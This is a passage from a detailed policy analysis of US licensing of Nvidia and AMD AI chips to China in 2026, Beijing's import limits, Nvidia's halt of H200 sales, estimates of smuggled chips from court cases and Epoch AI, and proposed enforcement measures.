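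BIS did not apply the pooled limit for Nvidia and AMD chips that Bloomberg had described in March. A pooled limit on each corporate group would have cut approvals for ByteDance and Tencent by 75,000 chips each and for DiDi by about 25,000. The total cut would have been about 175,000 chips, a fifth of everything BIS had approved.

AMD's approvals for the four buyers in the table total 300,000 chips, about ten times the 29,600 MI325Xs that the Institute for Progress estimated the 50% volume limit would allow. That many would fit under the limit only if US customers bought about 600,000 MI325Xs. Perhaps they did, and the estimate was far too low. BIS may also have applied the limit loosely, or some of the licences may be for another AMD chip such as the MI308, since the tables don't specify models. If the licences are for the MI325X, whether a per-customer limit counts the two vendors' chips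 together matters much more than the earlier estimates of AMD's US sales implied.

The disclosure also drew criticism over the buyers. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, which together received approval for 272,000 chips, are on the Pentagon's list of companies it links to China's military. Chris McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, called it "astonishing" that more than 30% of the chips went to such companies, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. But only Tencent was on the list when BIS approved the licences. The Pentagon added the other three in February, withdrew that list, and added them again in June. Being on the list doesn't in itself prohibit exports to a company.

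### What Beijing let in

BIS marked the approved applications "Approved, not shipped". In mid-May, Reuters counted about ten licensed buyers of the H200 and no deliveries. Beijing had told its technology companies to wait, according to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*. The Decoder's *Ten Chinese firms including ByteDance reportedly get US clearance for AI chips* reports that US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said China was blocking the purchases to protect its own chip industry and avoid depending on the United States. Lutnick had an interest in blaming Beijing for the lack of deliveries, since his department had approved the sales, but later reporting from Chinese and industry sources supports him.

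On 14 July Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "very few shipments against licenses for H200s and equivalents" and called the quantity "trivial", Quaggin reported. "Equivalents" would include AMD's MI325X. Kessler's answer also covered Hong Kong, so there can't have been a large stock of licensed chips there in mid-July either.

Chinese companies need permission from the National Development and Reform Commission, the government's economic planning agency, for each purchase. In July The Information reported that officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek to expect limited quantities of H200s for training. The total could be fewer than 200,000 chips, and Beijing wanted the companies to use Chinese processors first for inference. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters story from November,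 repeats those terms and adds that Chinese chips can't yet match some of the capabilities that make the H200 useful for training.

The first sizeable deliveries came in August. The Financial Times reported that ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, and TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules* (2026) adds that several other companies were due to get similar numbers. The Financial Times also reported a US allowance of up to 100,000 chips per company, which doesn't match the May tables, where ByteDance and Tencent each have 75,000 Nvidia chips and 150,000 chips in all.

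Beijing wanted the companies to keep most of these allowances off the mainland and steered the chips towards Hong Kong. This was little use to the buyers, because Hong Kong lacks the electricity to run so many chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. If 75,000 H200s need a data centre of about 100 megawatts, ten companies with 90,000 chips each in Hong Kong would need about 1,200 megawatts. A company with an allowance of 100,000 chips could therefore own them all but run only the 10,000 or so that Beijing had let into the mainland.

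### Nvidia's sales and the Hong Kong stock

The firmest figure for 2026 comes from Nvidia's accounts. In the quarter ending 25 October, the company sold China $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That is 2.2% of the $107.6 billion Nvidia reported in total data-centre sales.

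At the January price of about $27,000 per chip, $2.4 billion buys about 89,000 H200s. In the previous quarter, when China first allowed sales, the H200 brought in less than 1% of data-centre revenue. Nvidia's total revenue that quarter was $96.2 billion, so those sales came to less than $1 billion, or fewer than 36,000 chips. Over the two quarters, Nvidia sold at most about 125,000 H200s to China at that price.

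This calculation depends on an uncertain price per chip. If Nvidia records its revenue after the US government's 25% cut, it earns about $20,000 per chip, and $2.4 billion would correspond to nearly 120,000 chips. If it sold many of the chips on boards of eight with extra networking parts, it earned more per chip, and the same revenue would correspond to fewer chips.

In early November two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were stored in Hong Kong, awaiting shipment to the mainland. At $27,000 each they would be worth about $16 billion, nearly seven times Nvidia's $2.4 billion in licensed sales for the quarter. A lower price could not plausibly explain the difference, because the chips would have to sell for $4,000 each.

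The most likely explanation is that Nvidia or its distributors still owned most of the stock. A vendor normally records revenue when a buyer takes control of the goods, so chips waiting in a warehouse for a Chinese import permit can stay on its books as inventory. The Financial Times' August report supports this, as it said Nvidia itself held about 500,000 H200s, built largely for Chinese customers. Nvidia's reported stock of 700,000 H200s in late 2025 was large enough to make this possible.

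Late sales don't explain the gap, because Nvidia's forecast for the current quarter includes no data-centre computing revenue from China (Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026)). Selling 500,000 chips between 25 October and early November would have added more than $13 billion to that forecast.

The figure of 600,000 may also be too high. It comes from two unnamed people, and two other records make it hard to reach:

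- Kessler described shipments to the mainland and Hong Kong as trivial in mid-July. Nearly all of the 600,000 chips would have had to pass through the United States for testing and arrive in Hong Kong in less than four months, at a rate of more than 150,000 a month.
- At least 300,000 of the chips that BIS had approved by 11 May were AMD's, which leaves at most 580,000 for Nvidia. A stock of 600,000, on top of the chips already on the mainland, would need further licences. BIS may have granted them from the 23 applications still under review in May.

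So either BIS licensed many more Nvidia chips over the summer, or the stock was smaller than reported, or some of it was in Hong Kong without a licence for a Chinese buyer. The intended buyers are also unknown, as is whether any of them had paid deposits.

The gap between the chips sold and those admitted to the mainland is smaller. One person told Reuters that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months. If "several" means five, they received 50,000 chips in total, and if all ten licensed buyers received 10,000 each, the total is 100,000. Nvidia's sales over the two quarters may have been somewhat higher, so some of the chips it sold probably stayed in Hong Kong. Three people also told Reuters that small quantities had reached China through intermediaries and indirect routes, without saying how many.

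| Count | Number of chips | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested from BIS | 3.4 million | December 2025 to May 2026 | BIS tables |
| Licensed by BIS | 879,868, of which Nvidia at most 580,000 | 11 May | BIS tables |
| Sold by Nvidia | about 89,000 | Quarter to 25 October | $2.4 billion at $27,000 per chip |
| Sold by Nvidia | fewer than 36,000 | Previous quarter | Under 1% of data-centre revenue |
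| Stored in Hong Kong | about 600,000 | Early November | Two people, to Reuters |
| Admitted to the mainland | about 10,000 each at several companies | August to November | Unnamed sources, to the Financial Times and Reuters |
| Beijing's reported ceiling | under 200,000 | July | The Information |

This comparison includes little about AMD, which had approval for at least 300,000 chips. After the disclosure, a spokesperson said only that the company complies with US export law. Kessler's testimony suggests that few MI325Xs had reached China by July, and there is no comparable evidence for later months.

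### The halt in November

On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was "no longer shipping licensed Hopper data centre products to China". She gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent.

Jensen Huang, who had lobbied harder than anyone for sales to China, resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November, days before Kress's announcement. The board had been investigating his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of acting for China. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted sales to data centres abroad that give Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips. On the day of Kress's announcement, Nvidia also said it was forming a board committee on national security and export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips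 to China despite US approval*.

It is plausible that Nvidia gave up its H200 sales because they had become a legal and political risk and made up only 2.2% of its data-centre revenue. It also had little to lose because China had largely refused to accept H200s even before the halt, according to Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026)). Neither explanation accounts for the chips in Hong Kong. If Nvidia still owns them, it will have to find other buyers or write off their value, as it did with the H20.

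Trump's meeting with President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November doesn't appear to have changed the H200's status. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that the H200 remained the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers could have. When an interviewer pointed out that Nvidia had stopped selling it, he replied, "I wouldn't anticipate any change in the policy," as quoted in International Business Times Australia's *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*. The US licensing policy remains in place, but Nvidia, the main vendor, isn't using it. AMD has announced no similar halt, so its licences could still lead to deliveries if Beijing allowed them.

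### The orders for RTX Pro 5500 cards

Limits on licensed chips don't cover products slow enough to be sold without a licence. In October Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of one such product, Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics card, at a combined list price of more than $35 billion, or about $11,700 per card. That total is nearly fifteen times Nvidia's licensed H200 sales in the quarter to October.

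Reuters described the card only as less powerful than the H200 and compliant with export rules. Since October 2023 those rules have required a licence to sell China any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, so a card that Nvidia can sell there without one must have a lower TPP, equivalent to less than about 0.3 H100e. Three million cards would add up to at most 900,000 H100e, roughly as much as all the chips BIS had licensed by May. If the card is only about as fast as the H20, the total is 450,000 H100e.

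These totals overstate what the cards could do for a developer training a large model. Earlier graphics cards in Nvidia's RTX Pro line for workstations and servers use graphics memory that is slower than the H200's HBM, and they exchange data through a server's standard slots instead of Nvidia's fast links. If the 5500 is built the same way, it can generate images and video and run models small enough to fit on one or a few cards, but without fast links it would be a poor substitute for the H200 in training or in running the largest models at high speed. The indirect benefit could still be considerable, because a company that moves its smaller models to these cards frees its H200s for training.

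The price also suggests that better chips are scarce. Because the RTX Pro 5500 provides at most 0.3 H100e, a buyer pays at least $38,000 per H100e, about 40% more than for an H200 at $27,000. A company that could import H200s freely would have little reason to spend $35 billion this way.

The cards may not arrive. Beijing wants companies to use Chinese processors for inference, the work these cards suit best. In September 2025 Chinese regulators told large companies to stop buying an earlier card made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. Nvidia's accounts also show no sign of large deliveries so far. If Nvidia counts the cards as data-centre computing products, its forecast for the current quarter includes no sales of them to China. If it counts them in its Edge Computing division, which took in $8.2 billion in the quarter to October, the order is worth more than four quarters of that division's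 revenue.

### Which government's limit restricted imports

During 2026, the main limit on chip sales to the mainland shifted from US licensing to Chinese import permits. Until the spring, BIS was still working through the applications. From May, Nvidia had licences for several hundred thousand chips that it couldn't deliver because Beijing's import permits limited the number. The companies known to have received H200s got about 10,000 each, less than a seventh of what BIS had licensed for each of the largest buyers. Even Beijing's reported ceiling of 200,000 was less than a quarter of the number BIS had approved by May.

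Washington set the limit for chips outside China. BIS returned the applications for 1.1 million chips in Southeast Asia, where Beijing's import permits would not have applied. Alibaba and ByteDance wanted to run those chips in data centres that already had access to power, so the refusal hurt them more than a licence for chips stored in Hong Kong helped them.

Even if Beijing had lifted its own limits, US limits would still have restricted some companies. Alibaba asked for more than twelve times as many chips as BIS approved, and 23 applications were still pending in May. BIS had already approved everything Tencent, Baidu and BYD requested, so a higher US limit would not have helped them unless they had reduced their requests to fit the existing one.

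Nvidia has shipped no new H200s since 17 November, so neither government's quota has determined their number since then. If shipments resumed, Beijing would have to admit more than seven times as many chips per company as it has so far before a 75,000-chip limit began to restrict the largest buyers' supply on the mainland.

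## Evidence on smuggled chips

Export licences and Nvidia's accounts leave out the chips that reach China without a licence. Nobody now disputes that such chips exist. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Their number is still disputed. Researchers have found a few dozen in Chinese procurement contracts, prosecutors allege tens of thousands, and one analyst firm estimates the total at more than a million. These figures count different things and partly overlap, so they should not be added together, as the Spanish-language technology site Diario TI warns.

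### Court records

Court cases offer the most detail about individual shipments, because prosecutors have to support their claims with purchase orders, bank records and messages. But the cases cover only the schemes investigators have found, and most of the figures are still allegations.

The largest case concerns servers that Supermicro, an American company, builds around Nvidia chips. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a Supermicro co-founder, the general manager of its Taiwan office and an outside broker with conspiring to divert servers to China. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 while posing as the final user. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.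 Fortune (2026) reported that the co-founder has pleaded not guilty and that Supermicro is not a defendant.

The $2.5 billion is the total of what the intermediary bought, though news stories often treat it as the value of the smuggled goods. Prosecutors have valued only the shipments of those few weeks, at $510 million, but they also allege that most of the other servers went to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed public estimate of smuggling, equates the $2.5 billion with about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e, assuming half were Blackwell B200s. At the same ratio, $510 million comes to about 29,000 H100e.

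The Justice Department did not name a Chinese buyer in its announcement. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* identifies Alibaba as the recipient of the $510 million in servers, without giving a source. If that is right, Alibaba received the equivalent of nearly 40% of its 75,000-chip licence allotment in a few weeks.

Prosecutors accuse Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade, a small Californian computer company, of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million to China, according to the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). Police arrested him on 1 October 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) reports that the servers held Nvidia A100 and H100 chips and that the paperwork gave Malaysia and Singapore as their destinations. One purchase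 order listed 27 H100 servers for about $7.6 million. At the usual eight chips per server, that is about $35,000 per chip, so $300 million would buy roughly 8,500 H100s. Prosecutors also say that Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian companies in 2024. This was presumably payment for some of the same servers, so it is not in addition to the $300 million.

Taiwan's case involves newer chips in smaller numbers. In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung charged a group that included employees of Nvidia and Supermicro in Taiwan. Stan (2026), in *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China*, reports nine defendants, while Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) reports eight. The defendants allegedly ordered 130 servers with B300 chips, of which 74 reached China. Customs officers stopped the other 56, according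 to Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*. At eight chips per server, the 74 servers held 592 chips, or about 1,400 H100e.

Guilty pleas cover far fewer chips. Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export. The Justice Department said that they and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At $35,000 per chip, that would be about 4,600 chips. But Epoch AI, using the plea agreement, counts only 1,776 that reached China, because the $160 million figure includes attempted exports.

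The table lists these cases and one more, in which US prosecutors brought charges in March 2026 over an order from a supposed Thai buyer. The H100e figures for Earthmade and Taiwan are calculated as above.

| Case | Value or quantity | What the figure counts | H100e | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro servers | $2.5 billion | All purchases by the intermediary | 141,000 | Allegation |
| Supermicro servers | At least $510 million | Servers traced to China in a few weeks of 2025 | 29,000 | Allegation |
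| Earthmade | Over $300 million | Servers smuggled in 2023 and 2024 | about 8,500 | Allegation |
| Thai order | $170 million | 750 servers ordered, 600 with controlled chips | – | Allegation |
| Taiwan | 74 of 130 servers | Servers that reached China | about 1,400 | Allegation |
| Hao Global | At least $160 million | Exports and attempted exports | 1,776 | Guilty pleas |

The only quantity a defendant has admitted is about 1% of the quantity prosecutors link to the Supermicro intermediary. The gap reflects the slow pace of the courts as much as the strength of the evidence, since prosecutors brought most of these cases in 2026.

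The Singapore company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, by November 2025, but Nvidia's checks of its sites found servers equivalent to about 86,000 chips. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China, or they may have been in transit, in storage or at sites Nvidia didn't visit. On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six related companies on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, though Megaspeed faces no charges. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the department's rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but doesn't find that any occurred.

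Huang testified that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed. He also said Nvidia had stopped selling to the company after it blocked some inspections, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). The Justice Department is investigating, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

### Procurement records, trade data and chips seen in China

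Some Chinese buyers name restricted chips in public contracts. C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade through public records, looked for such contracts from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026. Its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for 11.9 million renminbi ($1.7 million). That is about $30,000 per chip, close to the price of an H200 sold under licence. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry.

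C4ADS also searched trade data from Southeast Asia and India. It found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million together, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The average was $268,000, roughly the price of one H100 server in the Earthmade purchase order. C4ADS (2026) considers it almost certain that its findings understate the real volume, because it counted only chips that the documents named. Its search would miss shipments with false descriptions. The two findings together cover perhaps 450 chips, so they are evidence of who buys and by which routes, but very weak evidence of the total number of smuggled chips.

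A larger search gives the same impression. Costello (2026), writing for the data company WireScreen, examined more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records involving a network of 374 companies. Nvidia's A100, H100, A800 and H800 kept appearing in them after each round of US restrictions. He concludes that the controls caused friction and shortages but did not cut off military buyers. However, procurement notices record what an institution asked for, and it may not have received everything.

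Investigators have also linked a few of the newest chips to Chinese companies. In late November Bloomberg traced a GB300 rack, a cabinet with 72 Blackwell chips, to a data centre in Shanghai. A company there had offered it as security for a $14 million loan, and the serial number in the loan documents matched a rack built by the Taiwanese company Gigabyte, according to Thomas's *Jensen Huang Said Nvidia's Blackwell Racks Were Too Big to Smuggle*. Bloomberg found a second Blackwell system at the same site but could not establish how either had reached China. Lava, an Israeli security firm, detected 32 B300 chips on the network of the state-owned operator China Telecom but could not determine their physical location.

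Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, analysed the published parameters of leading Chinese models, including DeepSeek's V4 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, and found patterns typical of training on Blackwell chips. Fernholz notes in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* that the chips could have been in a data centre outside China, and that using them there would not necessarily have broken US law. DePue's analysis is therefore good evidence that Chinese developers use Blackwell chips, but weak evidence that the chips were smuggled.

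### Epoch AI's estimate for 2024 and 2025

Any estimate of total chip smuggling must account for undetected cases as well as known ones. Epoch AI combines two estimates, one starting from the chips that left legitimate supply chains and the other from the sellers in China.

The first method begins with a list of every known case from 2024 and 2025, leaving out shipments known to have failed. The list comes to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases dominate it:

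| Case | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | about 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Ten smaller cases | about 27,000 | about 30,000 |

Supermicro and Megaspeed make up 89% of the total, so the list depends heavily on an untested indictment and a gap in one company's inventory. To allow for this, Epoch AI assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of the Supermicro servers reached China, along with anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 Megaspeed chips. It also assumes that reports of smuggling are generally about 80% accurate, and that investigators and journalists have detected about a quarter of all diversion, with a range of 10% to 80%.

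Epoch AI runs a simulation that draws each of these values at random many times. A single calculation with the middle values shows how the parts fit together:

- Supermicro, at the middle of its range: 106,000 H100e
- Megaspeed, at the middle of its range: 55,500 H100e
- Smaller cases: 30,000 H100e
- Total: about 191,000 H100e
- After the 80% allowance for accuracy: 153,000 H100e
- Divided by a detection rate of 25%: 612,000 H100e

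The full simulation gives a median of about 530,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The shortcut is close enough to show which assumptions matter most. The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the rest at their middle values.

| Assumption | Range | Resulting total (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of diversion detected | 80% to 10% | 190,000 to 1.5 million |
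| Megaspeed chips that reached China | 0 to 50,000 | 430,000 to 790,000 |
| Supermicro servers that reached China | $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion | 500,000 to 720,000 |
| Accuracy of reports | 61% to 94% | 470,000 to 720,000 |

The detection rate alone accounts for almost the whole range of the simulation's results, and it is the assumption with the least evidence. Epoch AI drew on estimates that authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. It argues that the rate should be higher than for drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. Its published notes give the upper end as 80% in the main text but 60% in a footnote. Using 60% would raise the lowest result in the table from 190,000 to about 255,000.

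Using one detection rate for every case may also inflate the result. A scheme worth billions of dollars involves more people, bank transfers and warehouses than a sale of 200 chips, so investigators are more likely to find it. If they have already found most of the very large schemes, dividing the Supermicro and Megaspeed figures by a quarter adds several nonexistent schemes of that size to the estimate. On the other hand, the known cases may be only those where someone made a mistake. The Taiwanese case was discovered during a drug investigation.

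The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors in 2024 and spoke to 25 of them. The New York Times found nearly 100 shops offering restricted chips and spoke to 11. One seller told the newspaper that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order for 2,000. Based on such reports and an earlier CNAS study, Epoch AI assumes there were 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The midpoints of those ranges on a logarithmic scale are about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, or roughly 120,000 chips a year. Epoch AI then adds an allowance, about 18% of the total, for buyers who arrange their own imports.

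The weak point of this method is its estimate of chips per seller, whose upper end is almost 60 times its lower end. A few very large dealers could account for most of the trade. The Financial Times described one that sold nearly $400 million worth of chips during the three months in 2025 when the H20 was banned. Over both years, the method gives a median of about 700,000 H100 equivalents and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

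Epoch AI averages the two simulations, giving more weight to the first because it rests on indictments with specific quantities. The combined median is 660,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This is closer to the second simulation's estimate, despite its lower weight, because both distributions have a long tail of very high values. Averaging a very high draw from one with an ordinary draw from the other still gives a high value, which raises the combined median.

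Averaging the two methods also produces a narrower range than either gives alone, and some of that precision is doubtful. The methods share several cases, and chips from the Supermicro scheme may be among those that reporters saw on sale in China. Both methods could also be wrong in the same direction. Readers who distrust the averaging could use the first method's range, 180,000 to 1.6 million, which has nearly the same upper bound as the averaged range but a lower lower bound.

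Epoch AI estimates that dealers smuggled 159,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025. The annual figure tripled because dealers moved more chips and because about half of the 2025 chips were Blackwells, which Epoch AI counts as about 2.5 H100e each. The two-year total is about 466,000 physical chips. Fernholz attributes an estimate of two million smuggled chips to Epoch AI, but the upper end of Epoch AI's range is 1.1 million.

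Earlier estimates agree reasonably well with Epoch AI's. CNAS estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100e for 2024 and 2025 together, less than Epoch AI's figure mainly because ChinaTalk assumed fewer Blackwells. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the three studies were independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI used CNAS's assumptions about sellers.

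These estimates all stop at the end of 2025, so they leave out at least some of the Taiwanese servers, which went to China in January 2026. They also exclude chips that Chinese companies use in data centres abroad.

### SemiAnalysis's 1.5 gigawatts

In November 2026 the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware had reached China, a much higher figure. The estimate comes from the firm's own model of where accelerators go and excludes compliant chips such as the H20 and H800. SemiAnalysis didn't say how many chips this represented, how they were split between generations, or which power draw it had counted.

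Tom's Hardware divided 1.5 gigawatts by the chips' rated power, 700 watts for an H200 and 1,000 watts for a B200, to get between 1.5 and 2.1 million chips. But a data centre also needs power for processors, networking and cooling. If 75,000 H200s need about 100 megawatts, each accounts for about 1,330 watts, or 1.9 times its rated power. The table applies the same factor to the B200.

| Assumption | Watts per chip | Chips | H100e |
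|---|---|---|---|
| All H200, chip only | 700 | 2.1 million | 2.1 million |
| All B200, chip only | 1,000 | 1.5 million | 3.8 million |
| All H200, whole data centre | 1,330 | 1.1 million | 1.1 million |
| All B200, whole data centre | 1,900 | 790,000 | 2.0 million |

Only the third row falls within Epoch AI's range. The estimates also cover different periods, since SemiAnalysis's figure presumably runs into 2026. If smuggling had continued at the 2025 rate, another 400,000 H100e would have arrived by the end of October, for a total of nearly 1.1 million. The two estimates are therefore consistent only if SemiAnalysis counted the power of whole data centres and most of the chips were Hoppers. The second condition is unlikely, given Epoch AI's evidence that about half of the 2025 chips were Blackwells.

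According to Thomas in *SemiAnalysis Suspects US Intelligence Role in Jensen Huang's Exit*, SemiAnalysis also claimed that the Commerce Department shares its assessment, but offered no evidence. SemiAnalysis tracks the whole accelerator supply chain and may know of shipments that never came to court. But outsiders can't check its model, while Epoch AI has published its cases and assumptions. The SemiAnalysis figure is best taken as a sign that the upper half of Epoch AI's range is plausible.

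### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia has argued that the quantities are trivial. After Lava's discovery in China Telecom's network, a spokesperson said that governments, researchers and the media had found "less than one half of one percent in recent court cases" (Tom's Hardware, *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*). The spokesperson also pointed to tens of millions of Nvidia chips in service in approved countries and called smuggling "a nonfactor".

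Nvidia's figure of half of one per cent is about right for the smuggling documented in court cases. It amounts to 100,000 of 20 million chips, and the Supermicro case, by far the largest, involves about 80,000. But the figure leaves out smuggling that prosecutors haven't found. Epoch AI's median estimate is six times as high, at about 3% of the world's AI computing power, or 660,000 H100 equivalents. A share of worldwide sales also understates the chips' value to China, where 660,000 H100 equivalents would be roughly a third of all computing power. That is about as much as xAI had at the end of 2025.

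By December Huang had changed his emphasis. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) conceded that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them. He told the senators that the diversion happened among the customers of Nvidia's customers. The Taiwanese indictment partly contradicts this, because it accuses a sales manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office of helping the order go through.

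### Why a per-customer cap does not reach this supply

A per-customer cap works through export licences, so smuggled chips don't count towards it. A company with 75,000 licensed H200s and 30,000 smuggled B200s has the equivalent of 150,000 H200s in peak speed, but its licensed purchases are exactly at the 75,000-chip cap. BIS could deduct the smuggled chips only if it knew about them, and it would then have grounds to refuse the licence altogether. Counting Nvidia and AMD chips together does not change this, because all the cases described above involve Nvidia chips.

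A tighter cap may even increase smuggling, as the H20 ban of April to July 2025 suggests. The Financial Times documented more than $1 billion in sales of smuggled chips during those months, which Epoch AI converts to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e. Before the ban, China had imported H20s equal to about 220,000 H100e over at most five quarters, or at least 44,000 per quarter. Measured by processing speed, the documented smuggling roughly matched the legal imports that the ban had stopped. Some of the smuggling would have happened without the ban, and the comparison undervalues the H20's memory. Demand for smuggled chips appeared to fall when Washington lifted the ban, but it is unclear whether it recovered after Beijing discouraged H20 purchases.

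The largest companies would find it harder to use smuggled chips to replace those that a cap withholds. To make up for 75,000 H200s, a single buyer would need about 16% of everything Epoch AI estimates was smuggled in 2025. At 200 to 300 chips per order, that would take at least 250 orders. A scheme of the size alleged in the Supermicro case could supply that many chips, but an ordinary dealer could not. Smaller developers, whose needs are closer to what dealers sell, could replace a larger share of the chips they lose to a cap if they can pay resale prices of 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's.

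A higher cap on H200s would not end smuggling either. In 2025, dealers found that buyers most wanted the B200, which the US has never licensed for China. Beijing also limits imports through permits, which leaves demand unmet however many chips the US allows.

### What enforcement could change

Enforcement targets the chips that a cap misses, and its main problem has been locating chips after the sale. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) compare ten checks that could be in place within about a year. They rate document checks as having low effectiveness because sellers can forge papers and hide who owns a company. They rate visits to data centres as highly effective but too expensive for routine use.

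Visits can also fail, as two of the court cases show. In the Supermicro case, the defendants allegedly showed auditors thousands of non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China. In the Taiwan case, inspectors went in September 2025 to the data centre that was supposed to house the 130 servers. It lacked the racks, power and bandwidth to run them, but the sale went ahead. People who stood to gain from the sale were in a position to ignore the inspectors' findings. Avellar and Grunewald therefore propose independent auditors accredited by BIS, though no accreditation system exists yet.

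Their most promising check for the long run measures how quickly a chip replies to a trusted server at a known location. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds can't be more than about 1,000 kilometres away, which rules out mainland China. The method costs little and uses security functions the chips already have. It can't locate a chip in a box or a warehouse, so a seller would learn of a diversion only when the chip failed to report from its declared site. Nvidia says it has already introduced a monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, to help detect smuggling.

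BIS has a small budget and outdated technology, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that the $450 million the administration has requested for fiscal year 2027 would fully close the gap. Political will has also varied. Thomas cites an Axios report that President Trump approved tougher action on smuggling at least three times in 2026 and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick repeatedly delayed it. The Commerce Department disputes part of that account. Two bipartisan bills, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, would add export controls.

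The change most likely to matter soon is the rule that took effect on 19 November. It requires a BIS licence to ship advanced accelerators to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with exemptions for US companies and their subsidiaries, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. The declared destinations in the Earthmade case were Malaysia and Singapore, where such servers could then be shipped without a licence, and the Thai order relied on a similar claim. The rule would have done less in the Taiwanese case, where the declared user was in Taiwan.

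None of these measures recovers chips already in China. ChinaTalk's *Jensen Out, MATCH Act In?* explains that the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to restrict chip rental, would not cover them either. Even if smuggling stopped, Chinese companies would keep the hundreds of thousands of chips they have probably acquired since 2024, which would lose value only as they wore out or newer chips outperformed them.

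## Renting chips in data centres outside China

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy Nvidia's newest chips could usually rent them in a data centre in Malaysia, Thailand or Japan and use them over the internet. The reported limit of 75,000 chips per customer covered only purchases, and the chips for rent included Blackwells, which the United States has never licensed for China.

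### Why renting was legal

US export law governs the movement of goods, software and technology. BIS had long advised that selling computing time fell outside the regulations because the seller sends none of these to the user, according to *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a briefing by the American law firm WilmerHale. As a result, Nvidia chips could sit in the Malaysian region of Johor "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in", the investment manager Stephen Wu told AFP (*How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI*, The Korea Times).

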